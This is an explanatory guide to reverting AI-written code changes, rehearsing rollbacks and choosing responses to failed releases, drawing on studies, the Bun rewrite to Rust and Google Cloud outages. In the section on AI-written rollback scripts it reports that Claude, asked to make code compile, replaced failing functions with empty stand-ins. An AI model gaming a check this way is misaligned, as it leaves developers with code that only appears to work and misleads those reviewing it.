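Git reverts a commit by adding a new one that makes the opposite change, so the history keeps both. It works out this change from three versions of each affected file: the one just before the unwanted commit, the one just after it, and the current one. Git restores the earlier text where the unwanted commit's changes are still intact, and keeps later edits to other parts of the file. If a later commit changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict and stops until a developer decides what those lines should contain.

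For example, suppose an AI-written commit raises a shop's basket limit from 10 items to 20, and a colleague later raises it to 25. If the team then reverts the first commit, Git reports a conflict, and someone has to decide whether the limit should be 10 or 25.

A revert without a conflict can still break the program, because Git compares text, not behaviour. Suppose on Monday a team merges an AI-written change that makes the customer lookup ignore capital letters in email addresses. On Wednesday a colleague adds a sign-up form in another file that uses the lookup to check whether a customer already has an account. On Friday the team reverts Monday's change because it slows the site down. The two changes share no lines, so Git reports no conflict, and the program still builds. But a customer who registered as ann@example.com and now types Ann@example.com gets a second account, without her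 order history.

The tests may miss this too. Monday's commit probably included a test to check that the lookup ignores capitals, and the revert removed that test along with the code. Only a test that enters mixed capitals in the sign-up form would fail.

| What happened after the unwanted commit | Result of the revert | How the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the same lines or used the new behaviour | Clean | No problem |
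| Somebody edited the same lines | Conflict | At once |
| Somebody called a function that the commit added | Clean | The build fails, or the program stops when it reaches the call |
| Somebody relied on behaviour that the commit changed | Clean | Wrong results, perhaps weeks later |

Developers usually propose commits in a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. Merging a pull request often creates a commit with two parents, and a developer who reverts that commit has to tell Git which parent to return to. If the team later repairs the code and merges the same branch again, Git brings in only the repairs, because the original commits are already merged. To get the whole change back, the team has to revert the revert commit.

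### How quickly other code comes to depend on a change

The following figures are illustrative. A team merges 40 changes a day, and each has a 1% chance of depending on one particular earlier change. After five days and 200 merges, the chance that nothing depends on it is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

AI can shorten the time available. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that, at one company, pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09 between early 2025 and April 2026. If the team's merges rose by the same factor, it would make 418 in five days, and the chance would fall to 0.99⁴¹⁸, or about 1.5%. The chance drops below a half after 69 merges, which take 1.7 days at the old rate and less than one day at the new rate.

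This calculation assumes that every merge has the same 1% chance of building on a given change, independently of the others. In real code, some changes are more likely to be built on than others. Suppose half of all changes are in places that nobody builds on, and the other half have a 2% chance per merge, which keeps the average at 1%. After 200 merges, 51% of changes have no dependants, compared with 13% in the original calculation. But nearly all of these are in the half that nobody builds on. A change in the other half has less than a 2% chance of still having no dependants. So an approver should ask whether a change affects something like a single report page or a shared lookup function, and not rely on an average.

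Once one developer uses the new lookup, other developers may copy the pattern, and so may coding agents that read existing code for examples. The team would then have more code to rework after a revert, but the 13% figure would stay the same because it concerns only the first dependant.

### What revert rates can and cannot show

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

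| Measure | Before the target | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewing person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The paper calls the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. It estimates that, for individual developers, pull requests that revert something rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

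After the target, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which means that reverts seldom carried the label. The study does not show how often the team reverted AI-written code, because it does not trace which changes the team later reverted.

Even a good count of reverted changes would not answer either question, because a team reverts a change only if it notices a fault and finds a revert easier than a repair. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 40 have serious faults. It reverts 30 of these and repairs the other 10 with new code. A year later it merges 2,000 changes, of which 120 have serious faults, but other code now depends on half of the faulty ones, so it reverts only 60. The revert rate is 3% in both years, but the share of changes that are faulty has risen from 4% to 6%, and the share of faulty changes that the team could revert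 has fallen from 75% to 50%.

He and colleagues similarly warn that the share of reverts falls as volume grows, that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and that revert counts leave out defects that nobody has found yet. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. To measure removability directly, a team could pick 50 merged changes at random, try to revert each one in a scratch copy, and count the conflicts, failed builds and failed tests.

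DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a large survey from a Google research programme on how companies deliver software, found that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). In DORA's usage, instability roughly means more failed releases and unplanned repairs. According to Google Cloud (2025), a larger volume of changes leads to instability unless a team has controls such as strong automated tests and mature version control. A common recommendation based on the survey is to commit more often and to practise rollback and revert.

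That advice is sensible, but a survey cannot show that reverting itself helps, because teams that revert easily may also have better tests and smaller changes. The survey doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues. It covers many organisations, whereas they studied one company that was unusually well placed to adopt AI, and they counted reverts rather than failed releases.

Studies of public repositories mostly measure whether maintainers accept agents' code, not whether they later remove it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that they accepted 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Acceptance depends on the project and the task as well as on the code.

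*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) comes closer by comparing how often agents' and people's pull requests receive a follow-up fix. It also cites a finding that, after a merge, developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but when they do, it is more often to correct something. Another finding it cites is that 22.7% of the problems agents introduced, as detected by automated code inspection, were still in the latest version of the project. Neither finding gives a revert rate, but the lower rate of modification is a reason for caution, because developers may leave code alone either because it is good or because they are reluctant to touch it.

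### What Bun could return to after its rewrite

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude did this in 11 days for about $165,000. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, so the account is not independent.

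Just days before the merge, Sumner had said that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out", according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*. At that time, throwing it out would have cost little. Each later step made a return more expensive:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Way back afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Until 14 May | The Rust code was on a separate branch | Delete the branch |
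| 14 May | Sumner merged it, though he was not yet confident enough to release it | Return the main version to Zig, and drop or translate anything added in Rust since |
| 17 June | Claude Code began to ship with the Rust version | The same, and Claude Code would also have to go back to an older Bun |
| 20 August | The team released Bun 1.4 in Rust | Users can install 1.3.14, the last Zig version, without the fixes and features of 1.4 |

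(The last column is an inference from the sequence of events.)

Users can roll back by installing 1.3.14, and more easily than with most systems, because a toolkit like Bun keeps little persisted state of its own. But doing so also brings back old bugs, including 128 that the Rust version had fixed by July. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, tested one memory leak on both versions. Memory use exceeded 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on 1.3.14, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Earlier versions had also blocked Prisma's database connections when it restarted a paused service. Other users may have come to rely on tools such as Playwright, which tests websites in a browser and, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), has run on Bun only since 1.4.

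The old version also needs someone to maintain it. daily.dev mentions a proposal to delete more than 600,000 lines of Zig from the repository. The deleted code would stay in Git's history, but code kept only there receives no security fixes. An outside project, *Buz*, continues the Zig version, but it is a self-described early-stage experiment.

A team may also be able to reverse a rewrite by having AI translate the program again. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who argues that Bun has shown it could move to almost any language in a week or two, so "Rust is expendable". If he is right, a rewrite commits a team to much less than it used to.

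The port supports part of this argument. It succeeded largely because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language of the program they test. Developers could use the same tests, which include more than a million checks, to test a translation back into Zig. But that translation would be a third program with new faults, not the old version restored. The first port introduced 19 known faults that the Zig version did not have, even though it had passed every test. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in Zig but was left out of release builds in Rust. In another, a placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

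A return port could also take longer than a week or two. The first port took 11 days to write, but the stable release came 98 days after the merge, though the team was also adding features during that time. The necessary model has to be available too. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable, the model Sumner had used, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

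### Whether reversibility can stand in for understanding

Some people argue that a team need not understand a change it can undo, because the team can run it, watch the results, and remove it if anything goes wrong. This argument holds only if the team notices a fault in time and knows the change's effects, the old version still works, and nothing outside depends on the new one.

Automated checks probably catch many faults sooner than a reader would. A canary release can expose a rise in errors within minutes, and readers miss faults too. Bun's team runs a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes. However, monitoring detects only what somebody chose to measure. A wage calculation that is 2% too low triggers no error message, and someone who doesn't know the correct amount won't see that it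 is wrong. The team also has to notice a fault before other code depends on the change, which may mean within a day or two in the illustration above.

Human review of code is becoming less common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but they reviewed AI-written ones less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

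A team can record a change's effects on a closed test network, and limit them by restricting the program's permissions, without reading the code. But a test run may miss a job that runs once a quarter. Someone who knows the system well might think of that job, but such people are often not involved. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among pull requests that people wrote with AI, 67.5% came from contributors who did not own the code and most closed without an explicit review.

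The old version usually still works, especially within hours of a release, when its data and inputs have hardly changed. This becomes less certain with time. An outside service may stop accepting the old version's requests, or a library that the old version uses may turn out to have a security hole. The old version may also work as before and still be unacceptable, as Bun 1.3.14 would be for Prisma.

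A team can most easily ensure that nothing outside depends on a change by letting only a few employees use it. The team can also put the change behind a feature flag and tell users that it may disappear. But users don't always wait for a stable release. Claude Code ran on the Rust version of Bun nine weeks before Bun 1.4 came out, and Prisma had also started a public service on that version.

If each of the four premises held for 90% of changes, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 66%. In practice they tend to fail together, because while a fault goes unnoticed for a month, dependants can appear and the old version can become outdated.

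The argument is therefore partly right. An approver doesn't need to know how a change works, but does need to know what it writes, what it sends out, who will use it and what a wrong result would look like. That is very little for a new colour scheme, but for a wage calculation it is most of what a careful reader of the code would want to find out.

### When the same AI writes the change and the rollback script

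An AI system that has just written a change is in some ways well placed to write the script that undoes it, because it has the details at hand and can produce in minutes a script that a busy developer might never write. But it may base both the change and the script on the same mistaken assumption.

Suppose a clinic with branches in London and Madrid stores appointments in local time. An AI system changes the program to use universal time (UTC) and writes a migration that wrongly treats every stored time as London time. In summer, London is one hour ahead of UTC and Madrid is two hours ahead. The migration subtracts one hour from every summer appointment, and the rollback script adds it back. A Madrid appointment at 15:00 becomes 14:00 instead of 13:00, then returns to 15:00, so a test that runs both scripts will pass for every existing appointment.

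But the new version converts new bookings correctly, using the clock on the patient's computer. It stores a 15:00 appointment in Madrid as 13:00. After a rollback, the script changes this to 14:00, and the patient arrives an hour late.

A second AI system can find some of these mistakes, particularly if it does not see the first one's reasoning. For Bun, Sumner had at least two separate copies of Claude review each piece of code. The reviewers received only the change and an instruction to assume that it was wrong. They caught serious errors, including memory that the program would have freed twice, but missed the 19 regressions. Copies of one model may well share an assumption, and a reviewer that sees only the scripts cannot learn how the Madrid branch records its appointments.

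A passing test can also mislead when an AI system meets the literal request without fixing the problem. When Sumner asked Claude to get the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. An AI system asked for a rollback script that runs without errors might similarly write one that ignores errors. The script's output should therefore be checked against answers from another source. Someone who knows the clinic could pick 20 appointments from both branches, including some made with the new version, and write down the correct time for each before seeing the output.

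### Rules for accepting an AI-written change

An approver can apply most of these rules without following the program's logic:

1. **Give each pull request one purpose.** If a pull request combines five changes, and each has a 1% chance per merge of gaining a dependant, the chance that all five are free after 200 merges is less than 1 in 20,000, compared with 13% for a single change. Renaming and reformatting should also be separate, because they alter so many lines that reverts of earlier work will often conflict with them.
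2. **Separate data changes from behaviour changes.** Reverting a pull request leaves the database as it is, so a schema migration needs a pull request of its own. With expand-and-contract, the team can revert the behaviour and leave the new column in place.
3. **Use new names for flags and settings.** An AI system may reuse a flag that looks idle, as Knight's developers did, so the approver still needs to search the old version for each name.
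4. **List every effect, and block the rest.** The pull request should name each table it writes to, each kind of message it sends and each outside service it calls. The team then gives the new code access to nothing else. If the list is incomplete, the program reports an error instead of sending emails that nobody expected.
5. **Set a date for removing the old path.** While the old code remains behind a feature flag, the team can switch back without a revert. Like a backup from before the release, the old code should stay until the slowest job that could reveal a fault has run and somebody has checked the results. A named person should then remove it in a separate pull request, because forgotten code can become as dangerous as Power Peg. Until then, the tests should cover both paths.
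6. **Keep the old build and everything it needs.** This includes the packaged program, its settings, and the exact versions of its libraries and build tools. The source code alone may not be enough, because a library may have disappeared or a newer version may behave differently. The prompt that produced the code is no substitute, since the same model may write something different the next time.

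A wholesale rewrite cannot satisfy the first rule, but a team can still separate translation from redesign. Sumner kept Bun's structure and behaviour as close to the Zig version as he could and left most of the redesign for after the release. Reviewers could therefore treat almost any difference in behaviour as a fault. A team that approves such a rewrite should also decide how many months it will keep fixing security holes in the old version. Without those fixes, users can no longer safely return to it once someone finds the next serious hole.

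## Rehearsing the rollback and deciding whether to use it

Nobody knows whether a rollback procedure works until someone has carried it out under realistic conditions. Rehearsing it before the release exposes faults while there is still time to fix them. It also gives the people on duty during a real failure some idea of how likely the rollback is to succeed, which they need to know before attempting it.

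### The upgrade-downgrade test

Amazon rehearses in a test environment that has several servers behind each service, in separate locations, as in production. Simulated customers create and read records in quick succession and use every function continuously. Engineers then take the environment through three stages:

1. They install the new version on about half the servers, so that both versions run together.
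2. They install it on the rest.
3. They roll back in the same gradual way until every server runs the old version.

Each stage lasts long enough for every function, background task and batch job to run at least once. A team can start a monthly job by hand.

Two of Amazon's earlier test set-ups never ran the old and new versions together, so they missed faults that later caused errors in production. One had a single server for each service, so the old version stopped before the new one started. The other had several servers, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. Amazon now uses the same deployment settings for tests as for production. An approver can detect both mistakes by asking how many servers the test used and how many the team updated at a time.

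The test must also change services in the same sequence as in production. Suppose a shop's checkout program writes orders, its warehouse program reads them, and a release introduces a new order format.

| Direction | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | The warehouse learns to read the new format | The checkout starts to write it |
| Rollback | The checkout stops writing the new format | The warehouse goes back to the version that cannot read it |

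The rollback reverses the upgrade sequence, with the checkout going back before the warehouse, because the warehouse must read the new format for as long as the checkout writes it. If 400 orders in the new format are still waiting when the checkout goes back, the warehouse has to process them before it goes back too. A deployment tool that repeats the upgrade sequence during a rollback would leave the warehouse with orders it can't read.

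DynamoDB's engineers test upgrading and downgrading its components before every deployment. They then roll the software back on purpose and test whether it still works, because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade. They say this has caught problems that would have made a real rollback difficult.

### Checking the data and restoring a backup

A rehearsal can finish without an error even if the old version misreads data the new one wrote, so the team should also compare values. Suppose the test script creates 100 orders before the upgrade, 100 while both versions are running, 100 under the new version alone and 100 after the rollback. It saves each order's correct total in a separate file. After the rollback, the old version reads all 400 orders, and the script compares its totals with the saved ones. The second and third groups matter most, because the new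 version wrote many of those orders.

The old version should then change the address on some of those 200 orders, and the script should check that nothing else in them has changed. Finally, the team should upgrade again, because after a real rollback it will probably fix the release and retry it on data that both versions have altered.

Amazon stores a format number with its data and counts how often servers read and write each format. If a rehearsal ends with a count of zero for the new format, it has not tested that format. After a real rollback, new writes in that format should fall to zero. If they don't, some machine is probably still running the new version.

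DynamoDB continuously checks its stored data by rebuilding a copy from archived logs and comparing it with the live copies. This finds failing hardware and some software faults. It would miss a price that a customer's program calculated wrongly, because the log and the live copies would contain the same wrong price.

The rollback test does not use the backups, so the team needs a separate restore drill. Someone who did not write the instructions should restore a backup on another machine, using only the passwords and documents that would be available during an outage. They should then start the old version on the restored data and check some known records. The time this takes determines how late the team can start a real restore. If a restore takes ten hours and the shop must open at 8:00, the team has to start by 22:00 the night before, even if it still hopes to find a repair.

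### How UpFuzz chooses stored data to test

A test script contains only the data its author thought of. UpFuzz, the tool built by Han and colleagues, finds unusual data by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs and then making variations of the most interesting ones. But even with very little data, an upgrade takes 31 seconds in Cassandra, 90 in the database HBase and 145 in HDFS. At 145 seconds each, a group of machines could complete fewer than 600 upgrades a day, so UpFuzz has to select which data to test with an upgrade.

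Ordinary fuzzers favour inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. This would not lead them to the Cassandra fault in which a query for one row returned two, because neither the row's position at a block boundary nor the deleted column causes new code to run. UpFuzz looks at the data instead:

1. It works backwards from the instructions that write to disk, to find which data in the program's memory ends up in storage.
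2. It compares the definitions of that data in the two versions and marks those that changed.
3. While the old version runs a test, UpFuzz inspects the data shortly before the program stores it. It looks for features that have not occurred in earlier tests, such as an empty value, an item at the edge of a block, or several such features in one table.
4. It makes most of its new tests by varying those in which an unusual feature was close to a changed definition.

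A test that produces a new feature always goes on to an upgrade. UpFuzz skips the upgrade for some of the others, with probability

P = 0.4 × e^(−0.3d),

where d is the number of times it has altered the test since the first random version. It therefore skips 40% of fresh random tests but only about 9% of those it has altered five times. After an upgrade, it compares the answers that the two versions give to the same read commands, so it can find wrong data that causes no error.

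The 15 format faults that UpFuzz found had these consequences:

| Consequence | Cassandra | HBase | HDFS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Lost or corrupted data | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Failed or wrong reads | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In one of the Cassandra faults, a deleted row reappears after the upgrade if someone creates the row and an index, empties the table and then removes the index. Two of the HBase crashes happen on any upgrade, whatever the data, so a single ordinary rehearsal should have exposed them. UpFuzz found seven of the 15 faults only when it used its analysis of data formats. Han and colleagues state that developers confirmed eight faults, although they list only seven as confirmed or fixed.

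UpFuzz tests upgrades, and all 15 faults occurred in upgrades for which the researchers had stopped every machine. The tool can also carry out a downgrade, since it reproduced a known HDFS fault that occurs on any downgrade, but the researchers report no new faults found that way. A team could presumably adapt it so that the new version writes the data and the old one reads it. Han and colleagues estimate that setting up UpFuzz for another system takes a graduate student about two weeks.

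### What a successful rehearsal leaves unproven

A system can pass UpFuzz without being tested for rolling upgrades, large groups of machines or background work. Like Amazon's single-server tests, UpFuzz's Cassandra tests used one machine, so they could not show what happens when two versions run together.

Other gaps are harder to close. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026), a survey of test methods, attributes the difficulty mainly to how storage systems behave. Simultaneous events may happen in a different order each time, and some faults appear only after state has built up over a long period. A rollback that works on a two-day-old test database may fail on one with five years of history. Rehearsing on a copy of production data, with personal details masked, reduces this risk.

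The system may also be in an unusual condition when it fails. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure at a London data centre on 20 October. A test of the emergency generators six days earlier had revealed problems, and staff had disconnected one of the two supply lines for repairs. When the other line failed, the generators did not start because their controller still detected voltage on the disconnected line and treated the site as having power. The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift, including manual steps they must complete before the batteries are empty. A software team could rehearse a rollback with one database server out of service, or with the usual administrator away.

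### Choosing among five responses

When a release goes wrong, the people on duty have five main options.

| Response | Facts that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the system | The harm is growing, nobody can undo it, and the cause is unknown | Customers may depend on the service, and some work stops halfway |
| Switch off a feature | The fault is confined to one feature, and the rest works without it | Damaged data and unfinished work remain |
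| Roll back | The trouble began with the release, and the old version has worked on data from the new one | Data or inputs have changed since the rehearsal |
| Roll forward | The old version cannot run safely, and the repair is small and well understood | The team installs hurried, barely tested code |
| Continue | The fault is minor and stable, and any intervention would do more harm | The fault is worse than it looks |

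Halting gives the team time, but they still have to repair the system afterwards. It is the right first step if a program is paying strangers and nobody knows why, but it isn't needed for a minor fault such as a misplaced logo, which can wait until morning. If the release has passed its point of no return, the team has to choose among the other four options.

Whether to continue with a half-finished deployment depends on what the software controls. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) accept continuing for ordinary web services, where an outage usually does more harm than a partial deployment, but not for robots or clinical software. They want those systems to return to the earlier version automatically, because a robot with a half-installed grasping program may move its arm wrongly while the operator is deciding what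 to do.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a company can halt a faulty system until it has a repair, at a cost of $120,000, or roll back. The rollback costs $50,000 if it works and $400,000 if it fails. If p is the chance of failure, the expected cost of the rollback is

$50,000 × (1 − p) + $400,000 × p = $50,000 + $350,000p.

If the rollback has a 30% chance of failing, its expected cost is $155,000, so halting is cheaper. At 5% the expected cost is $67,500, and the company should roll back. The two options cost the same at 20%.

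A rehearsal helps to estimate p, but a few successes prove little. If the true chance of failure were 20%, three independent rehearsals would all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Fourteen would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so 14 successes would be good evidence that the risk is lower. Few teams will rehearse that often, and repeats of the same test are not independent, since the same inputs will probably give the same result. Someone therefore has to judge how today's conditions differ from those of the rehearsal and raise the estimate accordingly.

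A quick check before the rollback may be worth more than a better guess. The team could start the old version on an isolated machine and give it a copy of today's data and inputs. Suppose this costs $10,000 in lost time and reliably shows whether the rollback will work. At a 30% chance of failure, the company would roll back in 70% of cases and halt in the other 30%:

$10,000 + 0.7 × $50,000 + 0.3 × $120,000 = $81,000.

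That is $39,000 less than halting straight away. A real check will miss some problems, so the saving would be smaller.

The answer depends heavily on how much a failed rollback could cost. If it would cost $4 million instead of $400,000, the break-even point falls from 20% to below 2%. A company that could not survive such a loss may reasonably halt at an even lower risk, because expected cost reflects only the size of the loss, not whether the company would survive it.

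### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

Anyone weighing a response to a fault has to consider the time the system needs to recover after the fault has gone. Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google Cloud stay within each customer's quota. Engineers had released new code for it one region at a time. The staged release did not expose the fault, because the faulty part ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. According to Google's full report, quoted in Willison (2025), this code had neither suitable error handling nor a feature flag. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

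Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They prepared a "red button", Google's term for a switch that turns off the faulty part, and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes, according to the copy of the report published by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer. Recovery took much longer. The other times below come from a shorter report by Google (2025).

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The policy with blank fields enters the database |
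| 10:49 | The outage begins |
| About 11:14 | The switch is ready |
| About 11:29 | The switch-off is complete |
| 12:48 | Every region except us-central1 has recovered |
| 13:49 | Google's stated end of the outage |
| 16:00 | AppSheet, a tool for building business applications, has recovered |

(The times for the switch are calculated from the start of the outage.)

The last recovery in the table came four and a half hours after the switch-off. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read their policies from. Cyber Security News reports that they lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random and increasing time before it tries again. If 6,000 copies each request data at a random point within a minute, rather than all in the same second, the database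 receives an average of 100 requests a second instead of 6,000. Backlogs added to the delay. GitLab's *Incident Review* notes that GitLab was still working through waiting jobs when most regions were healthy again.

A rollback would have restarted the same copies and could have caused the same rush. A team should therefore rehearse a restart under full load and, if necessary, start machines in small groups.

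Recovery also lagged behind the fix in two of Google's 2026 outages. On 27 February, a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors for customers using its Gemini models. Engineers rolled the change back, but service fully recovered only as the rollback spread and servers became healthy, almost two hours after the errors began. In London, power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but services were not fully available until 12:11, mainly because storage devices that had abruptly lost power needed time to recover.

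In the worked example, the $50,000 cost of a successful rollback should therefore cover the whole period until customers can use the service normally. If the company counted only the 40 minutes it takes to install the old version, but full recovery takes three hours, the real cost could be several times higher. At $150,000, the rollback would cost more than halting even if it were certain to work.

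### Who may stop the system

The engineer on duty should be able to halt the system or switch off a feature without asking anyone. Suppose a real fault costs $10,000 a minute, a halt costs $1,000 a minute, and it takes 20 minutes to reach a director. Halting for those 20 minutes costs $20,000 whether or not the fault is real. Waiting costs $200,000 if it is real. The engineer should halt if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. Knight Capital had no procedure for such an incident, and its router went on trading while the staff looked for the cause.

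Engineers are unlikely to use this authority if they expect punishment for a false alarm, so managers should say in advance that they accept some unnecessary halts. In a hospital or a power station, halting may itself be dangerous, so the plan should name a safe reduced service that the engineer may switch to instead, such as read-only access to patient records.

Restarting can usually wait, so a second person, ideally someone who did not write the change, should first confirm that the cause is gone and the data is sound. The same person should approve any rollback that could lose data or that the team has not rehearsed.

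A program can also decide when to roll back. DynamoDB deploys to a few machines first and rolls back automatically if errors or delays exceed a set limit. This is faster than waiting for an engineer to decide, and it is sensible while the old version is known to be safe. But an automatic rollback would also run after the point of no return, when the old version may damage data, so the team has to switch it off before then.

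Whoever has the authority to roll back also needs a working way to do it. The June 2025 outage affected services that Google's customers use to log in and to build, store and install programs, so a customer may have been unable to roll back its own program that morning. According to GitLab's log, Google acknowledged the outage on its status page only about an hour after it began, so a customer waiting for confirmation would have lost that hour.

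### What the written plan contains

The team should finish the plan before the release, while it can still save the old state. Qin and colleagues' deployment program prepares a function that can return to the old version before it makes the new one live. It also sets a deadline by which it must either accept the new version permanently or roll back.

The program logs the result only after it has tried the rollback, because an earlier entry could show a rollback as complete when it had failed and the new version was still running. Qin and colleagues caused 600 failures in their program and 600 in a variant that left the new version running. The log matched the version in use in every trial of their program, but in only a third of the trials of the variant. These rollbacks only changed which version was active, so the trials provide no evidence about damaged data. The program also doesn't guarantee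 an accurate log if the host machine crashes between the rollback and the log entry.

For the shop with the checkout and warehouse programs, the plan could fit on one page:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Signs of failure | More than 2% of orders fail for five minutes, or any test order shows a wrong total |
| First response | Switch off the new discount; if totals are still wrong after two minutes, halt the checkout |
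| Authority | The engineer on duty may do both alone; the head of payments approves a restart |
| Rollback | Return the checkout to build 418, let the warehouse process all waiting orders, then return it to build 207 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes (the rehearsal took 18); after that, halt and record the rollback as failed |
| Point of no return | Sunday at 02:00, when a script deletes the old price column; automatic rollback is off from 01:30 |
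| If the rollback fails | Keep the shop closed and repair the new version; restore the backup only if the data is beyond repair |
| Checks before reopening | The 400 test orders have correct totals, and no machine writes the new format |
| Emergency access | A separate login, and copies of both builds stored with another provider |
| Outsiders | The customer service manager contacts everyone who received a wrong price |

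Build numbers and staff change, so each plan needs a date and an owner. If the team changes the release after the rehearsal, even to fix a small fault, the plan describes a rollback from a version that the team will not install. The team should then repeat at least the part of the rehearsal that the change affects.
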